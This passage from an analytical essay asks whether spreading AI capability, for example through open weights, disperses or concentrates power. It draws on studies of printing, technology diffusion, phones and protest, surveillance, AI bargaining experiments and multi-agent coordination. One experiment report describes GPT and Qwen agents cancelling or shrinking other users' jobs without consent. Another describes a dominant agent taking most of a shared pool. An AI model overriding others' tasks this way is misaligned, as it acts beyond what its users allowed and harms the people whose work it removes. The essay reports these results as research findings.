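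Secular authorities, as well as ordinary believers, gained from the Church's loss. When a city became Protestant, its clergy usually lost their privileges and the authorities seized or destroyed the Church's property. Many princes and city councils welcomed the reformers for this reason. The wars of religion that followed may also have offset some of printing's economic benefits. In Germany, cities with early presses grew less than other cities between 1500 and 1800. Dittmar points out that the Thirty Years War, which emptied many of them, resulted partly from the religious divisions that printing had spread.

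Heinrich Kramer, a friar and inquisitor, used the press in much the same way as Luther. Church authorities had resisted his campaigns against witches. In 1487 he published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook that described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to find, torture and convict them. He aimed it at princes and their courts, who could act without the clergy. Europe had seen few witch trials before the fifteenth century. Between 1450 and 1750, courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

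Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether the handbook contributed to this. They recorded when each of 553 cities held its first witch trial between 1400 and the mid-seventeenth century, and compared these dates with the publication dates of the book's 28 editions. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued nearly three editions in the previous decade than when they had issued about one, the typical number. Cities were also more likely to start trials if their neighbours had recently held them.

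The evidence on printing is weaker than the evidence on neighbours. Cities closer to where a printer had issued the handbook were no more likely to hold a trial, so the result depends on timing alone. Something else that changed in the same decades could explain it. The researchers also don't know how many copies each edition had or who bought them.

Their findings on government are less favorable to the case for fragmenting power. The odds of starting witch trials were almost six times as high in self-governing cities as in other cities. Persecution spread without a central campaign, as local officials read the same arguments and watched each other. Strong, secure rulers generally tried to suppress it. But the emperor's law code of 1532 made harmful magic punishable by death, so central authority wasn't always a restraint. Local independence wasn't always dangerous either, since the odds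 were about 80% lower in cities in the Hanseatic League, which merchants mostly ran, than in cities outside it.

Luther and Kramer both bypassed the clergy who opposed them. Readers today may welcome one author's success and regret the other's, but a printing press works equally well for both. A company that screens requests to a closed AI model is in a similar position to those clergy, and open weights would let people bypass its screening whether their aims were good or bad.

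### Arriving sooner but used less

Printing took 50 years to reach 205 cities. Later technologies spread faster, but people in poor countries often used them much less. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separately measured the speed of adoption and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries.

Comin and Mestieri estimated how late countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them, after allowing for the fact that richer people buy more of everything. If we graph the number of telephone lines in two countries, relative to the size of each economy, both curves climb quickly and then flatten. If the second country's curve has the same height but starts 30 years later, that country has a longer adoption lag and will almost catch up eventually. If its curve levels off at a third of the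 height, the country has a lower intensity of use and will never catch up.

The table gives some of their estimates, averaged over all the countries with usable data, including rich ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
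| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The lag has shrunk everywhere, and it has shrunk faster outside the West (defined here to include Japan). But the gap in intensity of use has widened. On average, if one technology was invented a century after another, countries outside the West use the newer one about 40% less intensively, relative to the West, than the older one. This trend is a poor guide to any single technology, because the year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. For example, these countries use the internet more intensively, relative to the West, than they use cars, even though the internet is newer.

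In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times the average elsewhere. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth and found that differences in how technology spread could account for about three-quarters of the widening. Slow adoption mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. This result is calculated from a model rather than from a comparison of otherwise similar countries, and it assumes that diffusion curves have the same shape everywhere. It also does not explain why intensity of use diverged.

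Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, suggests that countries that start behind tend to stay behind because they lack the knowledge to use new technology profitably. Companies usually gain that knowledge from experience with older technology. Comin therefore thinks people exaggerate the potential for "leapfrogging", in which a poor country skips a stage, as when people without landlines buy mobile phones.

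Open weights can cut the adoption lag for a given model almost to zero. If the older pattern holds, inequality will then appear in how much people do with the model. AI might be an exception because people can learn to use a model by asking it questions, which they couldn't do with a spindle or a tractor. But a model can't supply electricity, hardware or customers to users who lack them.

### Why being first may not matter most

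Intensity of use may also decide which countries become powerful, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), Ding thinks it matters more how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies, which are useful in many parts of the economy, than whether it dominates a few new industries. Many scholars had assumed that a country rises through such dominance, by collecting the profits before others catch up. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Engineers had a practical industrial dynamo in the 1870s, but American factories saw their largest productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

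In a review, *Technology and the rise of great powers*, Meacci (2025) explains how Ding compares countries during three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because mechanics across the country learnt to make and use iron machinery, even though France had excellent scientists. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through far more industries and became the leading economy. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. Wellisz recalls how much this frightened American policymakers in the 1980s. Japan never overtook the United States, which Ding attributes to wider American adoption of computers. In each case, Ding argues that the leading country succeeded because it trained many ordinary engineers, rather than because it had the most brilliant inventors.

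Ding's three cases can't rule out other causes, and it is easier to identify the decisive technology once we know who won. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Drezner calls it "an apolitical theory" in the title of his review. That is a serious criticism of any account of great powers. Two world wars, for instance, did much to weaken Britain relative to the United States.

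If Ding is right, an AI company that is a few months ahead gives its country less of an advantage than headlines about an AI race imply. Hospitals, factories and small firms that use slightly older models well could matter more. This supports spreading AI within a country, but wide adoption at home is also how a country comes to dominate others, as Britain did when its mechanics made it strong enough to rule a quarter of the world. Ding's theory is about economic change over decades, so it is of little help in judging a lead that someone could use for a successful cyberattack next month.

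### Phones, 3G and protest

Studies of mobile phones and the internet give more direct evidence about people's power over their rulers. In 2020 the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei published a study of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, when most phones could do little more than make calls and send texts. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared places that got a phone signal early with places that got it late.

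Phone companies might have gone first to places where people were already more likely to protest. To account for this, Manacorda and Tesei used differences in how often lightning strikes. Lightning damages phone masts and makes coverage more expensive, so coverage spread more slowly where lightning was common, whatever the local politics. They found that phones increased protests mainly when the economy was doing badly. When national growth fell by four percentage points, protests rose 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none.

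They argue that phones helped people protest in two ways. People learnt sooner that the downturn was hurting others too, and they could find out whether others were going to protest. Many people will join a crowd of thousands but not a crowd of ten, so an easy way to learn other people's plans can lead those who are angry to demonstrate. The main doubt is about using lightning to estimate the effect of phones, because areas with frequent storms also differ in climate and farming, which may change how people there react to a downturn.

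In a 2021 study, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that going from no 3G coverage to full coverage cut the share of people with confidence in their national government by about six percentage points. 3G was the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video. The researchers combined coverage maps with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and tracked how opinion changed in each region as 3G arrived.

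The effect appeared only where governments didn't censor the internet, and it was stronger where they censored newspapers and television. It arose partly because people learnt about real corruption. After journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about hidden wealth, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their own governments were corrupt.

In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread, but the gains went to populist parties rather than to the rest of the opposition. So better access to information made rulers less secure without necessarily spreading power more widely. The study's findings also depend on the assumption that regions that got 3G early would otherwise have followed the same trends as the rest, although a check based on lightning gave similar results. People living under a repressive government may also hide their opinion of it from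 pollsters.

### How governments catch up

In *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), the political scientists Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød compared cities in more than 60 autocratic countries in the years around the Arab Spring of 2011. They estimated internet use from network traffic records. Fewer protests started in cities with more internet use, but once a protest had begun, the internet helped it continue and spread.

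Their explanation is that the internet helps the two sides at different times. In quiet times, an autocrat can use it to spread propaganda, block critics and identify organisers before they attract a following. Once a crowd is on the streets, news travels too fast for the censors, and protesters can change their plans by the hour. The study's weakness is that it has no independent influence on internet access, such as lightning, to help separate cause from coincidence. For example, a government may extend the internet first to the cities it controls best.

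Governments also improve their methods over time. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and two colleagues, studied facial recognition in China using local government contracts and reports of unrest from the 2010s. After unrest in an area, local police bought more facial-recognition software. To test whether the software worked, the researchers used the weather, since people protest more on fine days than in heavy rain. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the software.

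That comparison is clever but not conclusive, because a local government that buys facial recognition may also hire more police or pay off people with grievances. The researchers tested for some other purchases but could not observe everything officials did. They counted unrest using news reports, and officials who are good at suppressing protests may also be good at suppressing reports of them.

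Together, these studies suggest why a technology can help protesters at first and governments later. Protesters gain quickly because phones give them an easy way to reach strangers, which they lacked before. The police already had radios and a chain of command, so phones add little to what they can do. The government's gains take longer because it has to pass laws, train staff and buy equipment. It can then make phone companies register every customer and hand over their records. With those records, the government can use the messages that helped protesters find each other to identify suspects, and it can identify more of them as more people use phones.

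The government also has most of the other resources that surveillance requires, such as street cameras, identity photographs and officers to send to an address. In the contest formula, phones add a similar amount to everyone's strength, while surveillance software multiplies the strength of whoever already has the cameras and the police.

No single study follows a country through this whole sequence. The African data end in 2012 and the Chinese data mostly begin after that, so the difference between them might reflect how strong the governments were rather than the passage of time. Two other studies from China show that neither side's tools are guaranteed to work.

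In one study, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting past censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others read blocked foreign news until the researchers encouraged them with quizzes and small rewards. Many then kept reading it without encouragement. A censor can evidently rely on people's lack of interest as well as blocking. In the other study, published in 2024, Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analysed 13.2 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They found that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from city to city between 2009 and 2017 despite strict censorship.

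Governments can also shut off the internet. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. In November 2019, Iran cut off almost the whole country for about a week while its security forces killed hundreds of protesters. But blocking can backfire. In September 2025, Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms, which enraged young people already angry about corruption. Huge protests followed, the police shot demonstrators, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban. Some of the protesters then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead the interim government.

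An open-weight model on an activist's laptop keeps working during an internet shutdown, but activists can't use it to gather a crowd without a network. AI also removes the limit that staffing once placed on surveillance. East Germany's secret police needed tens of thousands of staff to read letters and listen to calls, and they could follow only some of the population. A state can use a language model to read everyone's messages, without the risk that a sympathetic officer might hide what he finds.

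Surveillance tools spread too. Beraja and Yang's team found that Chinese companies that won police contracts for facial recognition went on to develop more software for both the state and private customers, and were more likely to export it. In separate work, the team found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, particularly after unrest at home. A government that wants to watch its citizens can therefore buy tools that its own engineers can't yet build.

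## Experiments with unequal access to AI

Researchers can test whether AI adds a similar amount to everyone's ability, as phones did, or multiplies what people already have, as surveillance software did. Giving everyone the same assistant should shrink the gap between strong and weak performers if AI adds, and widen it if AI multiplies. Researchers can also have stronger and weaker AI agents bargain with each other on behalf of different owners, and compare how well the owners do.

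### When everyone gets the same assistant

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that the performance gap between workers shrank. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the best workers gained a little speed and lost a little quality. An earlier draft (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2023) reported a 34% gain for novices and low-skilled workers.

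A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Workers with the assistant identified customers' problems 8% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Their customers were just as likely as other workers' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. The effects were small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

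Workers who started with the lowest ratings gained the most. Those in the top fifth did worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back for more help. They used the suggestions less than others did, so they probably weren't relying on bad advice. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the best workers did worse, which isn't the outcome advocates of diffusion want.

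People who do the same job for the same company tend to be fairly alike. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited a more varied group of 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant had to read several documents about a business problem and answer an email from an imaginary boss. Some, chosen at random, could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

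Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree outscored the rest by 0.55 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen person from the more educated group would outscore one from the less educated group 65% of the time without AI and 54% of the time with it.

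Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had learnt something from the task. But they scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated AI users. Part of their new ability depended on the tool, and they would lose that part if the company behind it cut off their access.

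A trial in Kenya had a much less equal result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. A random group got free access to a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue and profits. But according to the final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners who had been below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have done over 15% better.

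The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each. But weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can lose money if they don't suit the business. Stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their circumstances, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

This may partly reflect the assistant's design. The researchers set it to give three to five pieces of advice in each answer, which left the owner to choose between them. The assistant in Argentina could write most of the reply itself. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a newer model might request details of an owner's costs before suggesting a price cut.

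More recent studies of other tasks still find that the benefits depend on the user's judgement. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average. Skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained the most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving participants a map of the main concepts made the results less unequal, so this gap may be easier to close than one in schooling.

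*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices who used AI coding agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. The agents also didn't help people extend the code accurately afterwards.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, though without random assignment. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in a success the company could verify, for instance by the code passing its tests, compared with 28–33% for users with at least an intermediate understanding.

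Profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software workers' rate. An accountant who knows exactly what a program must check can now get it built. The expertise figures are less certain because an AI classifier judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

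AI seems to narrow gaps most when it can do the bulk of a well-defined job, and it may widen them when people have to decide what to do. Building a business or organising a political movement is more like the task in the Kenyan trial than the one in the Argentine trial. As models improve, they should be able to do more of these jobs from start to finish, and the user's skill may matter less. But the quality and number of agents each person can afford would then matter more. These trials can't show how much, because every participant with AI had the same assistant.

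### When one side has the better agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. The baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, played both sides. Compared with that baseline, weaker models paid 1–2% more when buying from R1 and accepted prices 7–14% lower when selling to it. The sellers' costs stayed the same, so their profits fell by a larger percentage than their prices did.

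Weaker models also made basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, went over its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for R1. Some buyer agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Agents with large budgets bargained less hard and got smaller discounts.

These models are now old, and GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, was already old in 2025. But Zhu and colleagues describe a situation that could persist with newer models, in which consumers bargain through small models on their own devices while large merchants use far more capable ones in data centres. Spreading AI through open weights could easily lead to this, since the models people can run privately are usually weaker than the best ones a company can run.

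Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Claude agents then traded on their behalf for a week with no human involvement. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

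People whose agents ran on Opus completed about two more deals each than people whose agents ran on Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are roughly 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, so people with Haiku couldn't make up the difference that way.

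The people who lost out didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

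Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid Opus sellers $18.63. The Haiku buyers might not notice this disadvantage, because someone who pays $24 for an item they value at $40 is pleased with it and has no reason to think a better agent would have got it for $19. However, the market was small and friendly, and Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the better one is worth paying for.

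*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The results suggest that the most capable model doesn't always win, but among models from the same company, the more capable one usually took more of the joint profit. For example, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

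Among models from different companies, bargaining style could matter more than general ability. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48%. Someone who pays for the model with the highest test scores may therefore get a poor negotiator.

The biggest influence on the split was how patient the experimenters said each side was, which explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce. In principle, anyone can gain this advantage by telling an agent to act patiently. But a supplier who must pay wages on Friday can't wait, however patient its agent pretends to be, while a large company usually can.

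Capability made the clearest difference in avoiding losses. The weakest group of models agreed to a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. A simple program that checks each deal for a loss could prevent this, so people with cheap agents could avoid the worst mistakes even if their agents never bargained as well as the best ones.

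Money can also matter when both sides have the same model. *SCARCE* (2026) had AI coding agents bid against each other and gave one of them a larger budget. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the richer agent won 84% of contested rounds when it had its full budget and still won 53% when its budget was depleted. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent bid too much early on and ran out of money, so its larger budget gave it no lasting advantage.

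If everyone has an agent but the rich have better ones, money will probably move steadily from poorer people to richer ones. A household that spent $30,000 a year through a weaker agent would lose $600 if it overpaid by 2% and $3,600 if it overpaid by 12%, though most goods have fixed prices. This harm is far less severe than the conquests of Mexico and Peru, because a buyer can refuse a bad offer. Economic advantage could still turn into power if the winners spent their gains on better agents and won by more the next time.

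People's failure to notice is more troubling for the argument that spreading AI capability limits power. In foraging bands, people acted together against a bully because they could all see what he was doing. Customers who each lose a few dollars to a better agent, and rate the deal as fair, see no reason to organise. They would need someone to compare prices across thousands of deals, and the companies that run the markets are in the best position to do that.

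*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: guaranteeing everyone a basic agent, or letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching by ability would prevent mismatches among individuals but would be hard to apply when a customer has to deal with a bank or an airline. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users. A weaker agent may still be much better than none, but the bargaining experiments didn't compare the two.

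### One agent each or one for everyone

Equally capable agents can still do badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios in which several people wanted the same limited resource. In some runs, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In others, a single coordinator agent served everyone.

The experiments used four settings. In the first, researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. In the second, programmers shared a queue for getting their changes into a piece of software before a deadline. In the third, patients competed for urgent appointments at a full clinic. In the fourth, groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models in the first three settings.

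| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget: value of finished jobs | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue: value of accepted changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

*The first two rows give percentages of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases that succeeded.*

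In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

One cause was that no agent took charge of the shared problem. When the number of agents sharing the AI budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the proportion fell from 82% to 25%. Groups also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished. In the software queue, the coordinator almost always put the more valuable of two changes first, while separate agents did so less than half the time.

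Agents also acted before they had read their messages. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of cases but had read it in time in only 47–67%. At the clinic, when Opus 5's agents failed a patient whose details had come in over several calls, at least one agent usually had all the facts by the end. But the agents tended to offer the patient a later day rather than move someone else's routine appointment.

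GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group can get more done when a few agents override the rest. Overriding others in this way is a small-scale form of the domination that spreading AI capability is meant to prevent.

Using copies of one model can make coordination harder still. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of one model, Sol, completed 6 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. Across all groups, agents requested the most popular resource about equally often in both conditions,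 but within a group, agents given the same number tended to choose the same resource, while different numbers spread their choices out. Different numbers didn't help another model, Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource whatever number they saw. A million people running the same downloaded model could get in each other's way like this even if they wanted to cooperate.

Losses like these would weaken an alliance of many weaker groups against a strong one. Opus 5's separate agents got less than half as much out of the shared budget as the coordinator did. If the nine rivals in the earlier example, who pool their strength against one leader at *m* = 3, lost the same proportion of their strength, the leader's chance of winning would rise from about 1% to about 10%. Sharing an AI budget is different from fighting a war, and a company with thousands of agents has to coordinate them too,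 but the company can give them all the same goal and orders.

Much of the damage was easy to repair. At the clinic, three extra instructions, including one to book urgent patients on the same day, raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. In the software queue, agents did better than the coordinator once they had information about which changes mattered most and, in Sonnet 5's case, an instruction to drop the last one. When the researchers reran group orders that Opus 5's agents had failed, the agents succeeded 46% of the time with no changes and 73% of the time when the system stopped them from paying until they had read their messages.

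Separate agents don't always need a single agent in charge, but they do need shared rules, and whoever owns the booking system or the marketplace is likely to write them. Choosing between giving each person an agent and having one agent for everyone is therefore partly a choice about where to put central control.

A single shared agent would concentrate power more directly. The coordinator in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments read everyone's requests and had no interests of its own. A real one would belong to a hospital, an online platform or an AI company, which could put its favourite customers first. The experiments also judged most groups by total value, so a coordinator could score well by dropping the least valuable jobs. The people who wanted those jobs done might reasonably have preferred their own agent.

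*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) examined what happens when the agent in charge has its own interests. Four AI agents drew from a common pool of resources, and when they had equal power, they shared the proceeds almost equally. The researchers then gave one agent a dominant role, and a measure of equality fell by an average of 4%, 10% and 21% in three versions of the game. In the harshest version, a dominant GPT-4o-mini took about 96% of what was left in the pool, while a dominant o3 took about 21%. These are old models, and the figures for newer ones could be quite different. But the rules gave both models the same power in the dominant role, so the other agents depended entirely on the dominant model's restraint.

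Paliskara and colleagues also tested an intermediate setup, in which each user kept a separate agent but the group had a leader with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of leader improved results for groups of every size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than they had with a coordinator, even if the leader could only advise. The advisory leader's role was much like that of leaders in foraging bands, who relied on persuasion.

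This approach didn't beat the coordinator in groups of sixteen, and millions of people may one day have agents that share the same roads, markets and power grids. The agents in these experiments also had little reason to defy a leader, because their users' aims conflicted only mildly. Agents for rival companies or hostile states might ignore advice that would lose their owners money or make them less secure. The owners would then need someone to enforce the rules, and they would find that enforcer hard to restrain unless they could replace it or leave.

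## How far AI capability had spread by late 2026

In the bargaining experiments, researchers chose who got the better agent. Outside experiments, who gets the better agent depends on how soon good models become free to download and who can afford the hardware and staff to use them. By December 2026, the models had spread much further than the hardware or the money.

### The lag in general ability

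From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The average gap was three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in the 2026 period, its researchers counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of that day's best open-weight model.

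This method favors open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. The lag rose to six months when the open model had to score higher.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) gives a similar figure. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. On 1 September, the four best models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis were closed, and the next four were open.

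The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares the best open models with the first closed models to reach the same scores. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on another Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

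Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so launch-day figures understate how far behind open models usually are.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in hacking.

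By September there was hardly any lag in some kinds of work. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 entered a ranking for building web pages in first place, and came within half a point of OpenAI's Sol on a test of command-line work. But Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 in professional knowledge work by 92 points on the rating system used in chess, where a player with that lead would expect to score about 63% against the other. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

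### What a lag of months is worth

If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every *D* months, then by the earlier formula a leader *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the follower can. Task length is again the time a skilled person would need. An AI often finishes the same task several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

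Mozilla estimated that task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models are ahead by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Two months later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time for public models at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3.

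| Lag | If task length doubles every 5.5 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 5.8 months (Amazon Ergo on 3 December) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 9 months (the middle of the range for private benchmarks) | 3.1 | 5.7 |

*How many times longer the leader's tasks are. The lags come from different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable.*

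Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens. In the contest formula, a factor of 1.74 gives the stronger side a 64% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 84% at *m* = 3. A factor of 2.3 raises those chances to 70% and 93%. These figures hold only if a side's strength is proportional to the length of task its AI can handle, which nobody has shown.

Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months. If its trends for open and frontier models had both continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. That looks less likely if the frontier is now doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November. However, METR used new, harder tasks for that estimate, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

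The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the November figure is equally stable, Mozilla's lag corresponds to a factor of between 2.2 and 2.6 in task length. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects every model equally cancels out when we divide one length by another.

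The meaning of the factor is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for them as half-hour ones. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose more steadily with length, so the factor should be a better guide to today's models, which work on tasks that take many hours.

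Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's work with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. OpenAI's real-world figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If useful ability doubles only once a year, a lag of 4.4 months amounts to just a 1.3-fold difference in that ability. An attacker with one well-defined task may get closer to the benchmark figure than a company trying to run its whole business with AI.

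### What a downloaded model still needs

Few people can run the open models in these comparisons on hardware they own. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it needs 550 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times what most good laptops have. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, the best model that fits on one server by ten, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip by 23. A dissident with a laptop is therefore much further behind than the gap between the best open and closed models suggests, unless she rents a machine and trusts its owner.

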